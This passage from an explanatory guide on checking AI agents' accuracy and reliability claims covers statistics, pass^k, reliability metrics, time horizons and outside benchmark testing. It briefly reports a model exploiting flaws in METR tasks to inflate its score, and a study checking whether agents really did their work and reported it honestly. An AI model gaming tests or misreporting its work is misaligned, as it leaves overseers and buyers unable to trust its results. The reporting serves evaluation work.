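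Transcripts also reveal problems that accuracy scores do not show. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a check of 14 AI models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model. The refund vendor should record the dollar amount of each error, because 780 errors of $5 and 780 errors of $500 produce the same accuracy score.

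Saved records let someone else check the result later. Sediqin and colleagues re-examined 84 recorded passes from five AI agents to see whether the benchmark's grader gave the same verdict when rerun, whether the agent had really done the work, whether it had reported honestly and whether the result was stable over five runs. Only 19 of the 84 passed all four checks. A pass also failed if the researchers could not rerun its grader, so not all of the other 65 were undeserved. Without the saved outputs and transcripts, nobody could have separated the 19 from the rest.

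### Requests that nobody has sent yet

Customers next year will buy new products, try new scams and perhaps learn which phrases make the agent give a refund. The vendor can't sample these future requests, so one might object that no test can support a claim about how the agent will perform for a future buyer.

The objection is correct, but the vendor can respond by limiting its claim to what it sampled. It could say, "In a test of 2,000 refund requests, drawn at random from 12 US clothing stores between January and December 2026, the agent resolved 92% correctly." That statement will remain true whatever happens in 2027, and the vendor's evidence fully supports it.

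Still, store owners will read the test result as a forecast, since they have no other reason to care about it. The vendor therefore needs reason to think the result will carry over, which its own data can provide. If accuracy was between 90% and 94% at each of the 12 stores, a thirteenth clothing store will probably get something similar. If it ranged from 75% to 98%, the average is a poor guide for any single store, and the vendor should publish the range. The vendor can also compare the first half of the year with the second to see whether accuracy held steady over time.

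If a store merely gets more disputed requests than before, the vendor can recalculate the weighted average to find the new expected accuracy. But if customers start sending AI-generated photos of damaged clothes, the old figure for disputed requests may no longer hold, and the vendor has to test again before it can honestly claim any particular accuracy on such requests.

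## Measuring how reliably the system succeeds

Suppose the refund vendor draws a random sample and its agent gets 92% of the requests right. The sample may, by chance, have contained more easy requests than usual, and the agent may handle the same request differently tomorrow. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but the vendor has to give the agent the same request several times to measure how much its behavior varies.

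### The margin around 480 out of 500

The usual way to show how much luck could have affected a score is a 95% confidence interval, a range built from the sample by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For percentages near 100, a good choice is the method that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If p is the share of correct results and n the number of requests, the interval is

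(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down at the extremes. For 500 correct results out of 500 it gives an interval of exactly 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 99.2% to 100%.

Wilson's formula gives a range of about 93.9% to 97.4% for the vendor's 480 out of 500. The agent's true accuracy on real requests is 92.2%, which is below this range.

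The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the 500 requests were drawn at random from the requests the claim is about. The vendor's staff had chosen mostly simple requests, and the agent's expected accuracy on that mix is 96.1%, which is inside the interval. If they had chosen 5,000 requests in the same way and the agent had got 4,800 right, the interval would have narrowed to 95.4–96.5%, and the vendor would have been more confident in the wrong number. Adding a margin of error to a score on hand-picked cases mostly makes the score look more scientific, because a confidence interval can't correct a biased sample.

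### How many random requests a claim needs

The vendor wants to advertise "at least 90%". It can set up the test so that an agent with a true accuracy of only 90% would pass at most 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test), while an agent with a true accuracy of 92.2% would pass 80% of the time (80% power). With p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.922, the number of requests it needs is about

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

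which comes to about 1,070. The agent passes if it gets at least 980 of them right, or 91.6%. With only 500 random requests, the vendor would have roughly an even chance of failing, even though its claim is true. With the 2,000 requests it had planned to grade, it would pass about 96% of the time.

The number rises steeply as the advertised figure approaches the true one:

| Advertised claim (true accuracy 92.2%) | Random requests needed |
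|---|---|
| "At least 90%" | 1,070 |
| "At least 91%" | 3,370 |
| "At least 92%" | 113,000 |

A company can keep the test small by advertising a figure a couple of points below the score it expects. It should also fix the number of requests in advance. If it checked the result after every hundred requests and stopped as soon as the agent was passing, an agent with 90% accuracy would have many chances to pass by luck, and would do so far more than 5% of the time.

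These calculations assume that requests are independent, but requests to the same store share the same products, policy and customers. Suppose the vendor draws 2,000 requests from 12 stores, about 167 from each, and the agent's true accuracy varies between stores with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. After a standard correction, the sample provides only about as much information about stores in general as 750 independent requests would. That is fewer than the 1,070 the vendor needs, which is another reason to recruit more stores instead of grading more requests from the same 12.

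Smaller groups have wider margins of error. About 160 of 1,070 random requests would be in languages other than English. If the agent gets 128 of these right, its score is 80%, with an interval of about 73% to 85%. The vendor had decided to advertise only if accuracy was at least 75% in every context, and this result doesn't establish that. To have an 80% chance of showing it, the vendor would need about 440 non-English requests. A random sample would need about 2,900 requests to include that many, so drawing extra non-English requests and reweighting the results requires less testing.

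### Claims about very rare errors

A company that advertises a tiny error rate may find no errors at all in its test, and has to work out what that proves. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the company needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

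If a refund agent pays the wrong person in none of 500 random test requests, the vendor can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 3/500, or 0.6%, of requests. At 10,000 requests a month, that could still mean up to 60 misdirected payments.

Pieces Technologies advertised a severe hallucination rate of fewer than 1 in 100,000. Supporting that claim takes about 300,000 independent trials without an error, which would cost $1 million at five minutes per check and $40 an hour. If the testers find one error, they need about 474,000 trials in total.

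The product also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. An agent that makes 1 error in 200,000 meets the advertised standard, but would get through 300,000 trials without an error only 22% of the time. An agent that makes 1 error in a million would do so 74% of the time.

A company that counts automated variants of the same cases as separate trials can overstate its evidence. If a tester takes 3,000 patient records and makes 100 slightly different copies of each, the 300,000 results are not independent, because a program that reads one record correctly will probably read its copies correctly too. The evidence could then be closer to 3,000 trials than to 300,000.

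### Eight attempts at the same request

So far each request has had one attempt. The standard measure of whether an agent succeeds every time is pass^k, the probability that it succeeds on all k independent attempts at the same task. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that it succeeds on at least one of k attempts.

To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For example, if the agent gets a request right in 8 of 10 runs, pass^2 is C(8,2)/C(10,2) = 28/45, or 62%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method gives slightly high estimates on average because it can count the same successful run twice. The estimate for pass@k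 is 1 − C(n − c,k)/C(n,k), which gives 98% for k = 2 in this example. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ greatly on both measures:

| Agent with 92% average accuracy | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 92% chance of success on every request | 51% | almost 100% |
| Always succeeds on 92% of requests and always fails on the rest | 92% | 92% |

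Most customers send a request once, so pass^8 isn't the share of customers who get the right decision. It matters more for fraud, because a fraudster can send the same false story from eight accounts. If the agent has an independent 92% chance of refusing each time, it will refuse all eight only 51% of the time, so almost half the time at least one payment goes through. A store also has trouble explaining why two customers with the same broken toaster got different answers.

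The difference also determines how the vendor can improve the agent. If errors are random, the vendor can have the agent decide three times before it pays and follow the majority, which would raise accuracy from 92% to about 98%. If the agent always fails on the same requests, voting won't help.

A high pass@k is useful when there is a way to identify the successful attempt. A programmer can let an agent try five times and keep the version that passes the tests. A refund agent has no such check, and a correct decision on the fifth attempt doesn't recover money it wrongly sent on the first. Advertising pass@k as accuracy therefore counts successes that the buyer may not be able to use.

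### How much scores change from run to run

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It tested 12 configurations, combining three AI models, two agent programs (which give a model its tools and manage its steps) and two settings of temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words). Each configuration was run on all the tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

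Each configuration's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing changed between its ten runs. The model DeepSWE-preview, for example, averaged 31.4% with one of the agent programs, but its runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer could have published the result of any one of these runs as the score. A single-run score in this study typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

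Setting the temperature to zero did not make results fully repeatable, though in theory it should make a model give the same answer every time. Small rounding differences and the way servers process many requests at once still caused variation, and one configuration's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agent then reached a different solution. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2 scored about the same either way. A vendor that sets the temperature to zero for consistency should therefore check whether this makes its product worse.

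The study also shows that real agents fall between the two extremes in the table above:

| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^5 if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

The last column is the average raised to the fifth power. The measured pass^5 is far above it for both agents, so each solves many tasks nearly every time. But pass^5 is also well below the average, and a customer who saw only "63.5%" would not know that Devstral-2 solves fewer than half the tasks dependably. The same method applies to a refund agent, but the exact numbers don't, because these models are fairly small or specialized and score far below the best current systems.

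Repeated runs don't replace a large sample. If the refund vendor ran 500 random requests ten times each, it would have 5,000 results from only 500 different requests. With a single run, the standard error of the score is about 1.2 points. Ten runs would cut this to 0.4 points if all the agent's errors were random, but would leave it at 1.2 if the agent always failed on the same requests. The vendor could sensibly grade one run of all 2,000 requests for its accuracy claim, then rerun a few hundred of them eight times to measure consistency. It has to do the reruns on copies of the store's systems so that customers don't receive repeated refunds.

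### Twelve measures of reliability

pass^k covers only repeated runs under the same conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed a broader definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics. Each runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

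| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs |
| | Types of action | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and the like between runs |
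| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats or tool names change |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
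| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity among tasks in which it did |

An agent that gets a task right in four of five runs has an outcome consistency of 0.36 on that task. An agent that gets it right all five times scores 1, but so does one that gets it wrong all five times, so the metric makes sense only alongside accuracy.

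The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because a good average can hide rare disasters. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, its safety score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. At that rate, a store that used the agent for 10,000 requests a month would have 200 violations a month.

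The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, counting GPT-5.2 at two settings as two models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (two settings) and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The study tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26. Each model attempted every task five times. It was also tested with five rewordings of each task, altered data formats, and tools that had a 20% chance of failing. After finishing, the model rated its own confidence, and an AI judge checked for rule violations.

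Overall reliability improved only a little over the 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, even for the newest models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Most agents chose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Models that reason before they answer were generally more reliable than those that don't, though their accuracy had improved more than their reliability.

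Most models handled failing tools and altered formats well, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. This is a concern for the refund vendor, whose customers might write "I want my money back" or "please reverse the charge". A test with one wording per situation would miss the problem.

Newer models were better at judging their overall success rate. Their ability to tell which particular answers were wrong had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models had become worse. This ability helps a refund agent choose which requests to pass to employees. Suppose an agent would get 780 of 10,000 requests wrong, and it passes on the 1,000 it is least sure of. If these include half of the errors, its accuracy on the other 9,000 rises from 92.2% to 95.7%. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, accuracy stays at 92.2% and employees have 1,000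 more requests to handle. The vendor must count those 1,000 as unresolved in both cases, so even in the first case the agent resolves only 86.1% of all requests correctly.

The most capable models broke rules least often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were again the most common violations.

The main result, that reliability lags behind accuracy, depends partly on how the researchers built the overall score. Robustness to faults and to altered environments makes up two-ninths of the score, and most models were already near the maximum on both, so that part could barely rise. Outcome consistency counts for only one-ninth. The separate finding that outcome consistency is low is therefore stronger evidence than the flat trend in the overall score. If anything, the reported consistency is too high, because with only five runs per task, an agent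 that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 on this metric instead of 0.

High average accuracy mathematically guarantees a minimum level of outcome consistency. An agent with 92% average accuracy can't score below 0.71 on outcome consistency, and one with 99% can't score below 0.96. But few vendors have an agent that is right 99% of the time, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that an agent will handle reworded requests reliably or avoid severe errors.

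The study is also small in places. With 26 tasks, each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score, and the researchers used only one agent program per benchmark. The newest models they tested already have successors. It seems safest for a company to use the twelve metrics as a checklist for its own tests, and to treat the flat trend as a warning that a more accurate model may not be more dependable.

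### One model, 17 hours or 3

METR's time horizons show how much a headline figure can depend on the success rate used to calculate it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Human time indicates the task's difficulty, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

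METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Skilled people first attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

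Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these horizons from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

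A seller could truthfully advertise Mythos Preview's time horizon as two working days, using the 50% success threshold, or as a morning, using the 80% threshold. The choice of threshold can also change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, though the confidence intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is certain.

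The list leaves out the newest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Many buyers would want better than four successes in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. Extending the curve for Mythos Preview to 99% gives a horizon of about three minutes, but that number is unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those that take 30, so the curve has the wrong shape in this region. Still, the three-minute figure gives a sense of how far a 50% horizon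 is from the dependability people expect of ordinary software.

A 50% horizon also mixes tasks that a model always solves with tasks it solves by luck. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer could therefore find the model reliable or useless, depending on which of these tasks their work resembles.

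Time horizons are uncertain even at a fixed success rate. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single value. METR warns that the tasks behind these figures can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, such as Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours.

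Cheating can affect the result even more. According to Metavert, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in some of the tasks, and its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust. A seller who picked the largest would lack sound evidence for it, even though it came from a real test.

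### How reliable is reliable enough

The right standard depends on what an error costs. Suppose an employee takes six minutes per refund request at $40 an hour, or $4, and the agent costs $1, so the store saves $3 each time. Suppose also that employees make the wrong decision 3% of the time. The store breaks even when the agent's extra errors cost as much as it saves:

highest acceptable error rate = employees' error rate + saving per request / cost per error.

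| Average cost of an error | Highest acceptable error rate | Accuracy the store needs |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 13% | 87% |
| $60 | 8% | 92% |
| $300 | 4% | 96% |
| $3,000 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

If each error costs $60, an agent with 92.2% accuracy is barely worth buying. On 10,000 requests, it saves $30,000 in work but makes 480 more errors than employees would, which costs $28,800. The store would also struggle to confirm this small saving with a test. Testing 1,070 random requests would give a 95% interval of roughly 90.4% to 93.7%, and at the low end of that range the agent would lose the store money.

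The store does much better if it gives the agent only simple requests. The agent gets 97% of these right, the same as the employees, so the store saves $18,000 on 6,000 of them with no extra errors. Employees probably make more mistakes on disputed requests than on simple ones, which would narrow the gap between them and the agent there. Even so, a buyer should apply the required level to each type of request, not just to the average.

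The reliability standard also depends on whose losses the store counts. When the agent wrongly refuses a $60 refund, the store keeps the money and the customer loses it. If the store counted only its own losses, it would find these errors profitable and set the standard too low for its customers.

The required reliability also depends on whether someone checks the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. If an employee reads every payment request before approving it, the store can tolerate a less reliable agent. But many people would stop reading the requests after a few hundred correct suggestions in a row.

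Rare but expensive errors can cost more than the agent saves. If the agent exposes customers' data once in 10,000 requests and each leak costs $50,000, leaks add an average of $5 to the cost of a request, more than the $3 the agent saves. To show that leaks are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the vendor would need 30,000 trials without a leak.

Testing alone becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and by the rule of three a direct test would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers therefore also rely on backup systems and careful analysis of how each part can fail. The refund vendor can add a similar safeguard inexpensively, such as ordinary software that blocks any refund that exceeds the original payment or goes to a different card.

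## How outside testers check a claim

So far the refund vendor has chosen, run and graded all of its own tests. A store owner may reasonably want a figure from someone who doesn't sell the agent. Outside testing takes four main forms, which differ mostly in who picks the test items and how much the tester can see.

| Form | Who chooses the test items | What the tester gets | Who runs the test | What becomes public |
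|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run of a public benchmark | The benchmark's makers | The same access as any customer | The tester | Scores, settings and often transcripts |
| Standing government programme | The agency, which hides them | Software that developers submit | The agency | Results for each submission |
| Commissioned laboratory or auditor | The laboratory, within an agreed scope | Whatever the contract provides | The laboratory | Whatever the contract allows |
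| Review with access to internal data | Mostly the company, in its earlier tests | Records and staff interviews | The company ran most tests, and the reviewer reanalyzes them | A report, minus redactions |

### Re-running a public benchmark

A tester can re-run a public benchmark without the developer's help. Epoch AI sends each question through the model's API, which lets programmers use the model from their own software. It keeps the developer's default temperature, adds no background instructions, and runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It then publishes the average score, the test code and, for most benchmarks, every answer. Visitors must pass a CAPTCHA to read the answers, which keeps the questions away from programs that collect training data.

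Epoch AI checked whether developers inflate their scores by comparing published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. It used a one-sample z-test, which divides the gap between the two scores by the standard error of Epoch's score. For GPT-5 this is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2, or 0.55. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time (p = 0.59).

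| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

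None of the gaps is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral endorsed.

However, the test would miss modest inflation. With these standard errors, it flags only gaps of more than about 4 to 6 points, so a developer that gained two points by reporting its best run would pass. The standard errors also seem too large. They mostly reflect the small number of questions, but the developers tested on the same 198 questions, so luck in the choice of questions should have affected both scores. The size of the gaps is better evidence. Leaving out Mistral, the developers' scores were only 1.1 points higher on average, which would mislead hardly anyone.

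The result also depends on which models are compared. Anthropic reported 65% for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. That gap is more than three standard errors, so this model would have failed the test. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, but it couldn't identify them because developers often don't publish their prompts. The comparison is therefore good evidence only about eight leading models on one simple benchmark. Developers have many more choices on harder benchmarks, where models use tools.

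### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored just over 25%, when models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored under 2%, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10%. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure in line with Epoch's, according to an article on BusinessGhana.

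One difference was the model itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the December score came from a prerelease version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, had also tested that version and called the public o3 "a different model", tuned for chat and product use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the foundation found the released model did much worse on the puzzles. According to Candid.Technology, an OpenAI employee said publicly that the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general.

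The computing budget probably differed as well. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have let the model compute for longer on each problem or used a better scaffold (the agent program around a model).

Finally, OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The difference in size can't explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained the same 180 problems and o3 had failed all 110 new ones, it would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5%.

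Scores can differ this much even when no prerelease version is involved. OpenAI reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, with a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11%, according to the blog post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch again listed the scaffold, the amount of computing power and the problem set as possible reasons, and said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. Outside testers who re-run a benchmark can find a discrepancy but often can't determine its cause.

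The only version of o3 that customers could buy scored about 10%, so an ad for it that cited 25% would have described a different product, even though OpenAI's December test may have been sound.

Epoch AI was only partly independent of OpenAI. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for 300 of the problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. Because OpenAI had access to the problems, it could have tuned its models on them, though nothing in Epoch's account suggests that it did. Epoch later published a result that was unwelcome to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the funding did not control its findings.

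The 50 problems with withheld solutions let Epoch check for such tuning, but not very precisely. If a model scores around 25%, its score on the 50 could differ from its score on the other 250 by 13 points through chance alone.

Both o3 scores also depend on a faulty test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark. A tester who re-runs a faulty benchmark repeats its errors, so two testers can agree on a wrong score.

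### Why the same model gets different scores

Even when testers use the same model and questions, they must make many small decisions that the benchmark's makers left open. Epoch AI reviewed these decisions and measured their effects or collected measurements of them.

| What differs | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording and temperature | One open model scored 74–80% on GPQA Diamond, a range that chance could explain |
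| Scaffold | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified |
| Type of API | Up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, by OpenAI's account, and 23 points on τ-bench, by MiniMax's |
| Company that hosts the model | Differences for every open model tested |
| Test environment | OpenAI could run only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for two models |
| Second AI model that grades answers or plays the customer | Can be sizable |

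Prompt wording matters little when a model only picks one of four answers, but much more when an agent has to look things up, run programs and recover from errors. An agent may fail a task only because its scaffold lacks a suitable tool.

Anyone can run an open model, and many companies rent out access to the same one, so test results can depend on the host. Epoch found hosts that returned empty answers, cut answers short or refused requests when busy. In one case, a fault between two services kept the reasoning-effort setting from reaching the model, so it scored the same on low, medium and high.

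Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right when requests go through, but one request in ten fails for technical reasons. If the tester counts the failed requests as wrong answers, the score is 72%. That score is appropriate for a product whose customers would meet the same failures, but it understates what the model can do.

Scores can change while a company is announcing them. When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared successive versions of the published figures. One score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% in the first version, 78% about three hours later and 83% the next day. A vendor that had used the first figure in a comparative ad would have had to correct it that evening. Astra's own score on a puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, had risen from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99%. OpenAI said it always verifies results before publication and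 such adjustments are normal. The benchmark's makers independently measured 99.9%, but only with a particularly powerful setup.

Epoch recommends using one standard scaffold to compare models, and the best available product to find out what a model can do. A tester checking an advertised success rate should use the setup that customers get, even if it performs worse than either.

### Whether the tester tested the product

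Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, seven chatbots answered questions about voting in a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that 14% of the answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%, so the overall rate is a poor guide to any one chatbot's accuracy.

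Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had gotten similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic explains that Claude learns from a fixed set of data and doesn't know about later events unless it looks them up with web search. If a tester leaves search off, Claude may give last year's voter registration deadline. Anthropic's own test used more than 600 prompts to see whether election questions triggered a search.

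The nonprofit's reply is also good if its web results were extensive enough. If it had asked 200 questions through each interface and a third of the answers were wrong on both, chance alone could make the two error rates differ by about 9 points. The interfaces could therefore really differ even if their results looked "comparable." Publishing both sets of answers to the same questions would largely resolve this.

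Companies made the same objection in 2024, when election officials and other experts rated half of the answers from several AI models as inaccurate. The testers had used developer interfaces, and a Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because people don't normally use a chatbot that way, according to Fortune (2024). The testers acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) that chatbots and developer interfaces don't always give the same answers, but pointed out that chatbots and other services are built on those interfaces.

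A county that builds a voter helpline on a developer interface is also a customer, and the test is relevant to that product, so calling it "meaningless" goes too far. But the test can't establish the error rate of the chatbot that voters use at home.

Another nonprofit, States United Democracy Center, avoided the problem by having users in six swing states question the free version of ChatGPT and the AI built into Google Search. CyberScoop reports that the group collected nearly 1,000 responses over two rounds. This method is slower than an automated test and harder to repeat exactly, but the companies can't object that nobody uses the product that way. For the same reason, an outsider should test the refund agent through a store's ordinary chat window.

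### A standing government programme

NIST's face recognition tests show how an agency can check many products over many years. NIST has large collections of photographs, including visa photographs, border-crossing images and mugshots, that it doesn't give to developers. A developer packages its algorithm as software that meets NIST's specification and submits it to NIST, which runs it on its own computers and publishes its error rates alongside those of other developers' algorithms. Developers can submit improved versions later, but NIST limits how often, so they can't find the best settings by trial and error.

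In the one-to-one test, the software compares two photographs and returns a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false match is when it accepts photographs of two different people, and a false non-match is when it rejects two photographs of the same person. A developer can always reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other kind. NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same false match rate and compares the false non-match rates.

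Advertisers could copy this practice. Suppose 10,000 honest travelers use an airport gate each day and the software wrongly rejects 0.5% of them, or 50 people. The vendor could lower the threshold until the software rejects only 20 and advertise "99.8% accuracy", without mentioning that more impostors now get through. The refund vendor could similarly make its agent approve almost every request, so that it rarely rejects honest customers but also pays fraudsters.

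A developer's rank depends on the test. The FTC cited IntelliVision's rank in the one-to-one test, where it placed outside the top 100 for false non-matches. In the one-to-many test, the software searches for a face in a large collection. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that an earlier submission to this test ranked 74th at matching border photographs taken at least ten years apart and 95th at matching visa photographs with images from kiosks. NIST's results also showed that accuracy differed between demographic groups, contrary to the company's "zero bias" claim.

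Because NIST tests algorithms on hidden images under the same conditions, its results are much harder to manipulate than those of a public benchmark. But they cover only the algorithm. A home security system also has a camera, which may point into the sun, and its seller may use a different version of the algorithm from the one NIST tested.

This approach is harder to apply to AI agents. A face recognition company can hand over a self-contained program, but most large AI models run on the developer's servers. An agency that sends hidden questions to those servers must either trust the developer not to record them or keep writing new ones. To test refund agents, the agency would also need a simulated store, with orders, policies and a payment system that every vendor's agent could use.

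### A commissioned laboratory or auditor

A company can also hire an outside laboratory to check a particular claim. The two sides first agree on the claim, the product version and the standard for success. The laboratory then chooses or approves the test items, the company gives it access to the product, and the laboratory runs the test and writes a report. Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies lets Pieces use an outside auditor in this way.

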